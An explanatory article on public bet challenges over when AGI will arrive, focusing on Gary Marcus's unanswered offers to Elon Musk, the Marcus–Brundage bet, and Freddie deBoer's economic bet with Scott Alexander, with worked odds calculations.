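# Unaccepted Bet Challenges in Public Arguments over AGI Dates

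## What a bet challenge is and what it is meant to prove

A bet challenge is a public offer to bet against a named person over something that person predicted. Such challenges are common in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI with roughly the breadth, flexibility and reliability of human intelligence. Sceptics and believers have challenged each other over when AGI will arrive, sometimes for very large sums, and many of the offers never became bets. The best known came from Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, who made several to Elon Musk between 2022 and 2026 and got no answer to any of them.

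The first challenge followed a tweet in which Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against that prediction. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake, others joined, and within days the pool had reached $500,000. Musk said nothing. On 3 June, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) addressed his silence in a Fortune commentary, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. "If Musk believes what he says, he should stand up and take the bet," they wrote. Otherwise, he should admit that his predictions amounted to "off-the-cuff hunches".

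Those lines rely on the sincerity inference, which holds that someone who refuses to bet on a prediction does not believe it. A person who believes a prediction expects to profit from a bet on it, and so would accept one. Musk did not accept, so by this reasoning he does not believe the prediction. In Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, the economist Bryan Caplan explains why a believer would expect to profit. He writes that as long as he is right about one disputed fact and his opponents are honest enough to bet, he will take their money, and he needs no wider theory of the world.

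The reasoning is much older than the argument about AI. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant called betting the usual touchstone for telling firm belief from mere persuasion. He imagined a man who talks as if he could not be wrong and would happily stake one ducat, but who realizes at ten ducats that he might be mistaken. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, restates the passage as a formal argument: if someone firmly holds a claim, he will bet on it; he will not bet; therefore he does not firmly hold it. The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in the first premise. Merle adds that the test works in only one direction, since a man who bets may have some other reason for doing so.

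Kant's version also allows for degrees of confidence, which the Fortune version mostly does not. The man with the ducats will bet one but not ten, so his refusal shows the limit of his confidence, and he may still be fairly confident. Wadhwa and Marcus offer Musk two choices, belief or hunch. But a hunch is a weak belief, so on a strict reading they accuse him more of exaggerating than of lying.

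### Stakes, odds and terms

Whether a believer should expect a profit depends on the numbers. The stake is what a side can lose, and the odds are the ratio of the two sides' stakes. Suppose one side risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and puts its own chance of winning at *p*. Its expected gain is *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is above zero when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. When the stakes are equal, it is 50%, so a person who says an event is more likely than not should, in theory, welcome an even bet that it will happen.

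Lopsided stakes greatly change what a bet shows about each side's beliefs. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published by Marcus and Brundage on 30 December 2024, announced a bet that the two had agreed. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, risked $20,000 to win $2,000 on AI systems managing eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. His break-even probability is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, so even someone who thought success 85% likely would expect to lose money by taking his side. Marcus breaks even if the chance of failure is only about 9%, so he could have taken the bet while thinking that Brundage would probably win. They added a note advising readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds."

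A bet also needs resolution terms, meaning the conditions, the date and the judge that decide who has won. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a good example of clear conditions, in an agreement that several economists, forecasters and others reached on X in August 2026. Yes wins if, by the end of 2033, the United States has a year in which real GDP per person rises 15% or more above its previous peak. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, put up $60,000 on yes, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 on no. At these 4:1 odds, the yes side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and the no side profits if it is below.

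No statistics office publishes a figure for AGI, so people who draft AGI bets have to define their own measures, and these differ. Wadhwa and Marcus described AGI as AI with "the power and flexibility of human intelligence" and required a system to pass three of five tests, one of which was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The agreement with Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware, and included Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries. By the spring of 2024 Musk was predicting something else, AI "smarter than any one human", and Marcus offered a new bet against that in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. A person can sincerely expect AGI in one of these senses by a given year and not in another. They can therefore turn down a particular set of terms without backing away from their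 prediction, although the two can look the same from the outside.

### Four ways an offer fails

An unaccepted offer is any offer that did not become an agreed bet. Its recipients may have ignored it, refused it and given reasons, made a counter-offer, or begun a negotiation that lapsed.

Musk did not answer Marcus, and silence is the hardest of the four responses to interpret. The target may have seen the offer and been afraid to accept, seen it and not cared, or never seen it. Famous people also receive far more challenges than they could answer. The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in December 2024, imagined having challenged Musk to a bet over a tweet about the financier Sam Bankman-Fried, and supposed that Musk would most likely have ignored him. If silence is the normal response to strangers, another unanswered challenge provides little information about AGI.

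When someone gives reasons for refusing a bet, outsiders have something to check. In his essay, Sumner explains why he does not bet on his own opinions. Small winnings would not be worth the aggravation. He knows that he would pay if he lost but cannot know that a stranger would, which tilts any bet against him. A large stake would come out of money that he shares with his wife. He also dislikes the idea that economics is a forecasting contest. His reasons are more than a list of excuses, because he has also passed up a bet at odds he considered favourable. Before the 2024 US election, he publicly put Donald Trump's chance of winning at 75%, when by his recollection the betting markets had it at 60% to 65%, but he placed no bet because setting up an account was too much trouble.

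In a counter-offer, the target proposes different odds, dates or conditions, which can be more informative than acceptance. Suppose a forecaster turns down an even bet that AGI will arrive by some date and offers instead to risk $1,000 to win $4,000. If the offer is serious, the forecaster puts the chance above 20%, and the rejection of even money suggests, though less firmly, that they put it below 50%. Recording the exchange only as a refusal to bet would omit its best evidence of what the forecaster believes.

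Negotiations can also lapse over practical problems with terms or payment. Under a post by the essayist Freddie deBoer, one reader complained that this kind of betting "devolves into endless lawyering over definitions", and another wished the winner good luck in collecting. Sometimes both sides want to bet but can't find wording that captures their disagreement. Don Geddis, a reader who answered Sumner, reported that friends who try to write a bet down often learn that they never disagreed. In either case, an observer learns something about the terms but little about whether anyone was sincere.

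These differences are why the four should not be counted together. A tally of "challenges declined" would combine counter-offers, which usually indicate some belief, with silences, which may indicate nothing, and the total would look like a count of insincere people. An inference of insincerity is most plausible when the target has seen the offer, the terms match the target's prediction, the stakes are suitable, and the target gives no reason or alternative.

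### Where the custom comes from

Physicians were issuing bet challenges in the seventeenth century. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) quotes one from about 1651 by chemical physicians, whom the standard physicians had shut out of teaching in the British schools. They challenged their rivals to a trial in which several hundred poor patients with fevers and pleurisies would be divided by lot. Each side would treat half and count the funerals, with 300 florins from both sides as the wager. Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, thought that academics had since come to be rewarded for being popular and eloquent rather than right. He wanted them to "put up or shut up" and back their claims with at least token bets.

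Hanson's contemporary example was Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of weather cycles. Corbyn had been betting with the bookmaker William Hill since 1988 at odds based on the official British forecasts, and by Hanson's account he was winning 80% of about 25 bets a month. The weather service would not make even token bets against him. Hanson thought this was unfair because Corbyn had earned a hearing. He did not argue that the forecasters secretly doubted their own forecasts.

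Hanson proposed a market in scientific claims, open to everyone, rather than relying on personal challenges. He imagined Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed for decades, offering a token bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance of vindication. Silence or ridicule would not have changed those odds, so opponents would have had to bet money to lower them or let them stand in public. When a challenge is addressed to one named person who doesn't respond, no price moves, and the challenger can only point out the lack of response.

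The slogan *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* is the title of a 2012 Marginal Revolution post in which the economist Alex Tabarrok defended Nate Silver. Silver, whose election model favoured Barack Obama, had offered a bet to one of his critics, and the public editor of the New York Times had objected that this was unseemly for a Times journalist. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest speaker, "so the willingness to bet signals honest belief." He added that Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1, and could have tossed a coin to choose.

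Tabarrok argues that accepting a bet is evidence of belief. The sincerity inference, that people who don't accept a bet don't believe what they say, does not follow from this. If betting is a nuisance for honest people too, many of them will decline, even if those who accept can still be identified as probably honest. Tabarrok also qualified his own claim in *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), where he asked whether bets reveal beliefs and answered "Usually but not necessarily." His exception was the economist Noah Smith, who had arranged bets with two people so that he could not lose.

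Caplan goes furthest. He credits Hanson with converting him, and in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) he calls intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards." In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, he says he wants to draw a bright line between serious thinkers who measure their words and frivolous ones who exaggerate and then claim that events have vindicated them. If everyone held to the norm, he writes in Bet On It's *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, a public figure who would not bet large sums on his literal statements would become a laughingstock. His boldest claim is that people who refuse "to make bets at all" are privately aware of their own ignorance. That claim is about people who turn down every bet on every subject at any odds, whereas Wadhwa and Marcus had one offer that had gone unanswered for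 three days.

On some internet forums, it is now close to a rule of etiquette to take a bet challenge seriously. A reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site where AGI dates are a common topic, advises people to either accept a proposed bet or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. The page allows exceptions, including doubt about whether the other side will pay. A topic page on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism movement, notes that some people offer bets to challenge critics they consider insincere.

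### The case against the norm

One of deBoer's readers objected that demanding bets is a custom among traders. It is reasonable there, the reader argued, because people who bet all day and suddenly lose their nerve do look suspicious, but it is "Not so good to inflict this on normal people." Another reader asked in reply why anyone should care what a normal person thinks about AI without a bet. This second reader was defending bets as a way to make opinions worth reading, not as a way to catch liars.

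Economists have objected too. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, feared that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan quotes him in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* and half agrees, but says the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism. Cowen also holds that small personal bets are mostly expressive, like loyalty to a sports team, and that how people spend their money and time is a better guide to what they think. Even Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, grants that in most social circles, offering to bet on a claim earns it little extra respect. The offer can seem aggressive or greedy there, or look like a rich person throwing money around.

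Musk has less of an excuse than a private citizen who mentions an opinion, because he makes dated predictions to a huge audience. Wadhwa and Marcus also argue that talk of imminent AGI helps Tesla by drawing attention away from the problems of its self-driving software. One of Caplan's readers had a principle that seems about right for such cases: if you are not confident enough to risk your own money, you should not be confident enough to insist that others take risks on your word. That is a good reason to want Musk to bet, but a weaker reason to conclude anything from the fact that he did not, since he has never accepted the traders' custom and so breaks no rule of his own by ignoring a challenge. The money is also unlikely to have tempted him. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for someone so rich, which undercuts much of the premise that a believer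 would accept the bet for the profit.

So the premise has to be tested, and several kinds of evidence can help. Records show who offered which bets and what replies they got, and the predictions themselves can be compared with later outcomes. Theory can help determine how much a refusal should shift an observer's opinion, and experimenters have offered people real bets on their own judgements. Press coverage shows whether a challenge that the target ignored affected the audience.

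## Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk, 2022 to 2026

Musk tweeted on 30 May 2022 that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year" and that he'd "be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." He also hoped people would be on Mars by then, according to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). Marcus offered to bet against him and got no reply. The next day, Marcus set out terms in an open letter on his Substack.

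Marcus's letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, is mostly about technology. Marcus reminds Musk that in 2015 he said truly self-driving cars were two years away, and that he has made much the same promise every year since. He argues that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, handles unusual situations poorly, and that seven years may be too short to invent the missing techniques and get them out of the laboratory. He also guarantees that Musk will not ship fully autonomous cars in 2022 or 2023, but bets no money on it. He leaves the AGI bet until last because he thought the term too vague for either man to bet on without ground rules.

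### The five tasks

Marcus took AGI to mean any flexible and general intelligence that at least equals humans in "resourcefulness and reliability". By his account Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who gave the term its current usage, was happy with that definition. But nobody can settle a bet by asking whether a machine is resourceful, so Marcus added five predictions, each beginning "In 2029, AI will not be able to". The tasks were:

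1. "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including who the characters are and what drives them;
2. "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations" and the like, going beyond the literal text;
3. "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen";
4. "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", either from a specification in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert user, and without gluing together existing libraries;
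5. "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature written in natural language" and turn them into a symbolic form that allows symbolic verification.

Marcus had adapted the list from something he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, for a person working with the forecasting site Metaculus. Its five tasks range from ones most people find easy to ones that require expertise. Musk would win if he or anyone else got AI to do at least three of them in 2029. Marcus would win if AI did only one or two, because, he wrote, nobody could then claim to have achieved the "general" part of AGI. He proposed a bet of $100,000 and asked Musk to get in touch to agree on the rules.

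These were decent terms for someone who expected AGI by 2029. Musk did not have to build anything, and he could win without a robot, since success on the film, novel and coding tasks would give him the three he needed. If each of the five tasks had an independent 60% chance of success, Musk's chance of winning would be about 68%, above the 50% he needed at even money.

Wadhwa and Marcus write that within a couple of hours of Wadhwa's decision to match the stake, there was a flurry on Twitter and Marcus's Substack drew close to 10,000 views. Other experts in the field then brought the pool to $500,000, though Wadhwa and Marcus did not name them or say how much each offered. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, tweeted that passing the tests would be real progress, and the conference World Summit AI offered to host a debate.

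Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had suggested placing the bet on Long Bets, a website for public predictions backed by philanthropic money. Kevin Kelly, one of the site's founders, offered Marcus on Twitter whatever help he needed to place it there, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* (2022). Kelly also proposed showing it next to an earlier, related bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The venue matters a little for the sincerity inference. If the money goes to charity, even a believer who expects to win can't expect to get richer, which further weakens the idea that Musk would accept for the profit.

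Marcus told VentureBeat that Musk's silence did not surprise him. He said it would be "terrific fun" if Musk responded, and that he would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line". On 7 June he added a note to his letter saying that a week had passed, the press had covered the bet widely, and Musk still had not been in touch.

### One million dollars, then ten

In April 2024, Musk brought his timetable forward, guessing in a live audio discussion on X (formerly Twitter) that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He based this on AI hardware, which he thought was growing at least tenfold a year, and on what he called many software breakthroughs. He also guessed that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years. Marcus set the second guess aside for the time being because he did not understand it,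 and offered to bet $1 million against the first.

Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor and the chief executive of ingk.com, offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus put the larger sum in the title of a new open letter to Musk. The letter was only a few paragraphs long and had no task list comparable to the one from 2022.

Within days Marcus had changed his tone, writing, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." He took Musk to mean that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. He based this partly on a clearer version of the claim that Musk had given on Joe Rogan's podcast in March. On that reading, Marcus and Hankejh could win by finding a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans can do and AI can't. Marcus thought there were probably hundreds of those, perhaps millions.

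Marcus listed 14 tasks. Eleven were things ordinary people do, such as learning the basics of a new video game within hours or writing a biography without inventing facts. The other three were feats that a few people manage occasionally: a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. He accepted that AI might do some of the tasks by the end of 2025 but did not believe it could do all of them.

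A rule that requires AI to pass every task is much harder to meet than the 2022 rule. As a rough estimate, if AI has the same chance *p* of passing each task and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing all 14 is *p*¹⁴.

| Chance on each task | At least three of five | All 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 99% | 23% |
| 95% | over 99% | 49% |

Real tasks are not independent, because a system that is good at one is likely to be good at others, so the true gap would be smaller. But Marcus offered the 14 tasks only as examples, and any other failure would also have counted in his favor. Someone optimistic enough about AI in 2024 to readily accept the earlier bet could still have been right to decline this one.

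The remark also seems to conflict with the Fortune commentary, where Marcus and Wadhwa told Musk to take the bet or admit to guessing, but the two can be reconciled. Marcus was judging the 2024 bet by his own beliefs, and he thought Musk's claim was almost certainly false. If Musk believed the claim exactly as Marcus read it, Musk should still have expected to win. But Musk may have meant something weaker. People often call someone smarter than another person without meaning better at every intellectual task. A machine could be smarter than any one human in that loose sense and still fail to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. If that is what Musk meant, he could ignore the offer and still believe his claim.

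Marcus's examples also went beyond his own interpretation of the claim, which was about intellectual work. Half of the 14 require a body or a vehicle, including cleaning an unfamiliar house and riding a mountain bike along forest trails. He never called the list the terms of a bet, so he might have dropped those items in a negotiation.

### The offers of October 2024 and August 2026

In October 2024, at the Future Investment Initiative conference in Riyadh, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do "anything that any human can do", "possibly" in one or two years. Mind Matters' *AI analyst Gary Marcus calls out Elon Musk on AI hokum* quotes Marcus's reply, posted on 30 October: "My offer to bet him a million dollars on this nonsense stands." Marcus did not mention Hankejh's extra money.

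The word "stands" implies that Marcus was repeating the April offer, but Musk's date had changed from around the end of 2025 to one that could be as late as October 2026. Marcus did not specify which date he meant. If AI had met the standard in the summer of 2026, Musk would have lost the April bet but been right about his later claim. Musk had also become more cautious. He said "possibly", which is compatible with a 20% chance, far below what an even bet requires.

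On 31 August 2026, Musk posted on X that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)" by the end of 2027. Two days later, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared the post with Musk's guess of April 2024 and accused him of quietly moving the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus added that he had offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times, and that Musk had not responded either time. He gave no tasks or other terms for the new bet.

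Marcus is right that the date slipped by two years, but the claim also changed. Musk's 2026 post excludes anything that requires "shaping atoms", which removes the cooking and driving that "anything that any human can do" covered in Riyadh. For the remaining tasks, he raised the standard from human to superhuman. He also dropped the hedges "guess", "probably" and "possibly". Of all his predictions, this one best suits an even bet, because someone who states flatly that a thing will happen ought to put its chance well above half. It would also be easier to test than the Riyadh claim, since a judge could ignore robots. But "anything digital" still covers every digital task, so one clear failure would defeat the prediction.

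### The offers compared

| | May 2022 | April 2024 | October 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Musk's claim** | Would be surprised not to see AGI | AI "probably" smarter than any one human | AI "possibly" able to do anything any human can | AI superhuman at anything digital |
| **Date** | 2029 | Around the end of 2025 | Within a year or two | End of 2027 |
| **Stake** | $100,000, then a pool of $500,000 | $1 million, then $10 million with Hankejh | $1 million | $1 million |
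| **Odds** | Not stated, apparently even | Not stated, apparently even | Not stated, apparently even | Not stated, apparently even |
| **Tasks** | At least three of five | None in the letter; 14 examples days later | None | None |
| **Judge** | None named | None named | None named | None named |
| **Response** | None | None, and none to the Wall Street Journal | None known | None after two days |

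Marcus's offers became less detailed as the stakes rose. In 2022 he wrote something close to a contract for a $100,000 bet. His million-dollar offers specified little more than a sum and a prediction by Musk, and the two sides would have had to negotiate the rest.

None of the offers named a judge, which may be their most serious gap. Marcus did not propose himself or anyone else to decide the 2022 bet, and several of its tasks depend heavily on opinion. For example, two honest people could watch the same robot make an omelette and disagree about whether it is a competent cook.

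Even the deadline of the 2022 bet was ambiguous, since Marcus's phrase "in 2029" could mean by the start of that year or by its end. In *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the tasks as things an AI could not do "before 2029". In the Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, Barnett asked about success before 2030. A system that first passed in June 2029 would meet Barnett's deadline but miss Alexander's.

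Alexander also noticed a problem with the novels. Language models could already discuss *Les Misérables* because people have written so much about it. He therefore supposed that Marcus meant a new book that nobody had discussed in the model's training data. That seems the sensible reading, but Marcus had not specified it.

The fourth task, on coding, had worse problems. The trader who set up a play-money market on it, Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, called the bug-free condition silly and untestable. The trader instead required that the AI's code have no more bugs than a person's version of the same project. The trader also ignored the rule about libraries, unsure whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly language, and announced that the trader, not Marcus, would judge the result. These changes make the question easier to settle, but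 they also make the task easier for AI to pass, so people who trade on this market are not betting on quite the same terms that Marcus offered Musk.

Marcus published two versions of his terms within four days. In the letter, he asked only that the novel-reading system give reliable answers that went beyond the literal text. In the Fortune commentary, Wadhwa and Marcus turned the predictions of failure into a list of things AI would have to do, and required the system to "show a real understanding of the material". A judge could check the answers, but philosophers have argued for decades about what would count as real understanding in a machine.

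The bet Marcus made with Miles Brundage in December 2024 reuses four of the five tasks, so it helps show how much work remained on the terms. Marcus and Brundage provided for a mutually agreed panel of judges who could consult anyone and take months to decide. They specified that the system must read new mainstream novels without seeing reviews, which solves Alexander's problem. They also suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that an achievement would count even if no company had attempted it.

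The mathematics task needed the most revision. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, he and Davis discussed a softer version, and "arbitrary proofs" became 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert. The proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that a system can trace back to them with limited extra reading. Marcus and Brundage left the number of extra pages to be announced. They also kept the phrase "bug-free" and the rule about libraries unchanged. The signed terms were still incomplete, but signing had given both men a reason to look for gaps and a panel to rule on any they missed.

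### The clarification of June 2024

Marcus has edited the 2022 letter on his site since it came out. The sentence about beating at least three of the tasks now includes a bracketed note, labeled as a later clarification and dated June 2024. In it, Marcus adds the words "with a single system" and explains that three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

Marcus's terms at first set no condition on how many systems could be used. The Next Web reprinted them on 3 June 2022, three days after his letter to Musk appeared, and in that copy Musk wins if he or anyone else beats at least three of the tasks.

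If in 2029 one company's program could explain films, another's could write reliable software, and a third's could formalize proofs, Musk would win under the 2022 wording because three of the tasks had been done, but Marcus would win under the 2024 clarification because no single system had done more than one. The clarification could therefore decide the bet, and it can only help Marcus.

The change was still a fair account of what Marcus probably meant. The bet was about generality, and he had explained the threshold of three tasks by asking whether anyone could claim the "general" in AGI with fewer, so it would be strange to win with a collection of specialist programs. He also marked and dated the change, which someone trying to rewrite history would be unlikely to do. But "obviously" is too strong, because he had invited "anyone else" to beat the tasks and had counted tasks without mentioning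 systems. A careful reader in 2022 could have concluded that separate systems would qualify.

Marcus gave no reason for the edit, but he was thinking about the criteria that month. On 22 June, *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024) corrected an essay in which he had wrongly reported that Kurzweil was pushing back his forecast that AGI would arrive by 2029. It linked to the 2022 letter as the standard for Marcus's opposite prediction. The exact wording was also beginning to matter, because by the autumn of 2024 forecasters on Metaculus put a 96% chance on AI achieving more than two of the five tasks before 2030.

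If Musk had accepted in 2022, Marcus could not have settled the point just by adding a bracketed note. Musk could have objected, and a judge might have had to choose between the literal wording and its purpose. Brundage could object, and the rule he and Marcus agreed on was milder. Six months after writing "with a single system", Marcus agreed that the tasks should not go to ten completely separate systems, but that some tailoring to each task was acceptable.

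Marcus did nothing wrong in revising an offer that nobody had accepted, but the revisions make the offer harder to cite as evidence. Musk's silence in June 2022 was a response, if it was one at all, to the easier terms, so it doesn't show that he turned down the harder ones. Who would have won could also depend on whether one uses the original letter, the Fortune list, the clarified letter or the markets' adaptations.

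### Whether Musk ever replied

Musk is not known to have replied publicly to any of the offers. A week after the first one, Marcus said he had heard nothing, and in mid-June 2022 Astral Codex Ten still called the bet "purely hypothetical". In April 2024 Marcus again said he had not heard from Musk, and that the Wall Street Journal had asked Musk's people about the bet and got no reply either. His September 2026 statement covers the million-dollar offers of 2024 and 2026.

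Marcus is the main source for these events, and he is not neutral. He is still a good source on whether Musk replied, because any reply would have gone to him and he had every reason to publicize it. When he reported no reply to the latest offer, however, only two days had passed.

It is harder to establish whether Musk saw the offers. The Next Web called it "virtually impossible" that he had not heard of the first one, a reasonable guess given the press attention. The evidence for 2024 is slightly better because a major newspaper sent a question to the people around him, though they may have ignored it without mentioning it to him.

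A general dislike of betting probably does not explain Musk's silence. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports a claim by the podcaster Sam Harris that Musk once bet him $1 million that the United States would not see more than 35,000 cases of Covid-19. Harris also claims that Musk turned on him after cases passed that number. If Harris is right, Musk has been willing to bet $1 million on a prediction, at least with a friend and on a number that other people would count.

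## Challenges that met a counter-offer, and offers open to anyone

Unlike Marcus, whose bet challenge Musk did not answer, Freddie deBoer received a counter-offer. In February 2026 he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy over the next three years. Alexander had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, and deBoer considered him an AI enthusiast. Alexander rejected the three-year term and offered a ten-year bet instead.

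deBoer chose the economy because he distrusted the usual vocabulary. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his complaint that "fuzzy terms like AGI" have no scientific definition and let people move the goalposts. Official statistics avoid much of that trouble, since nobody has to decide whether a robot is a competent cook.

DeBoer wins the bet if all 17 conditions hold on 14 February 2029 and loses otherwise. The table lists each condition with its price on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, where traders bet on each condition separately. The price is roughly the chance traders give that the condition will hold.

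| Condition | Price |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, below 0.60 | 92% |
| Real median wage in computing and mathematical jobs down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| Five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| Unemployment at most 18% | 89% |
| Inflation averages between -2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Median household income down by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
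| Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | 87% |
| S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Top 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates' wage premium at least 30% | 87% |
| Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
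| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity growth no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years | 78% |
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

deBoer named a sum and no odds, which normally means an even bet, with a break-even probability of 50% for each man.

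Most of the limits are very wide. GDP would have to grow about 10.5% a year for three years to break its upper limit. Unemployment could reach 17% and deBoer would still win. When readers complained about this, he replied that 18% should not sound absurd to people who predict that AI will soon put huge numbers out of work. He also pointed out that the rate had been about 15% only a few years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. He meant the pandemic, though TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, wrongly attributes the figure to the 2008 financial crisis. His terms make no exception for other causes, so a war or a crash could also lose him the bet.

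The last condition in the table is much stricter than it looks, because deBoer wrote only "occupational category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups, the smallest of which has about a million workers, but it also counts hundreds of narrow occupations, such as interpreters and translators. If the narrow ones count, deBoer could lose the bet because AI halved the jobs in a single small trade, even if the rest of the economy stayed the same. One of his readers suggested a minimum size of a million jobs.

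### Alexander's ten years

Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes Alexander's reply. He wrote that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects this large on the economy might take a few more years. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." Precariat Musings describes this as accepting the wager conditionally, but tripling the term makes it a different bet, and deBoer did not take it up. The matter was unsettled when he gave his interview on 18 February, and there is no public record of an agreement since.

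deBoer told his interviewers that this was motte-and-bailey rhetoric, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a narrower one under pressure. "If you really believe these things, 18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure," he said.

The charge holds only if Alexander made the extravagant claim in the first place. Other people had made such claims. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. TBPN Digest reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted the loss of half of all jobs within a couple of years, though this is a paraphrase and may be looser than what he said. Someone who believed either forecast should have liked deBoer's terms. But deBoer sent his offer to Alexander, a blogger with later dates, and then treated those dates as a retreat.

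Alexander denies having changed his mind. In a footnote to *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he cites statements he made when *AI 2027* came out, including that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario. He also said then that his median was in the later 2020s or early 2030s. By June 2026 it was 2034, so his dates had slipped a little, but he never predicted an upheaval by early 2029. deBoer has a better case against the scenario's publicity than against Alexander's forecasts, because a reader who knew only the title *AI 2027* could easily have assumed that everyone who worked on it expected AGI in 2027.

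His June figures make it possible to work out what the three-year bet was worth to him. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Suppose that AGI would break one of deBoer's conditions on the day it arrived. Drawing a straight line from 25% at the end of 2027 to 50% at the end of 2034 gives about 29% for February 2029. At even stakes of $5,000, Alexander's expected result would be

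0.29 × $5,000 − 0.71 × $5,000 = −$2,100.

That calculation is generous to deBoer, because Alexander does not expect the economy to change as soon as AGI arrives. He allows for a "diffusion gap" between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is actually doing half of them. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of under three years and a 50% chance on one of under ten. If the length of the gap is independent of when AGI arrives, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of under three years is 25% × 25%, or about 6%, and some of those cases would still come too late for the deadline. This is not Alexander's chance of winning, because one of the conditions could fail earlier or for reasons unrelated to AI, but such failures would have to be very likely to bring his chance to 50%.

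One of Alexander's readers overlooked the gap too, arguing that anyone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 should accept a bet at 3:1 that employment in knowledge work will be collapsing by the end of that year. The break-even probability at 3:1 is 25%, so Alexander could have expected no gain even from a bet on AGI itself, and a bet on employment was far worse for him. Other readers pointed this out. The challenger then said that he did not much mind whether the year was 2027, 2029 or 2030, but that a bet on a very distant year would be impractical.

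Alexander's ten-year counter-offer was for "the same bet". If that means the same thresholds, ordinary growth could break several of them by 2036, though neither man seems to have remarked on this. deBoer would have been foolish to accept without rescaling them. GDP would pass the 35% limit if it grew just over 3% a year for a decade. Productivity would pass its 20% limit at a little over 1.8% a year. TBPN Digest puts average productivity growth at 1.4% over the past decade and 2.7% in 2025, and ten years at the 2025 rate would add about 30%.

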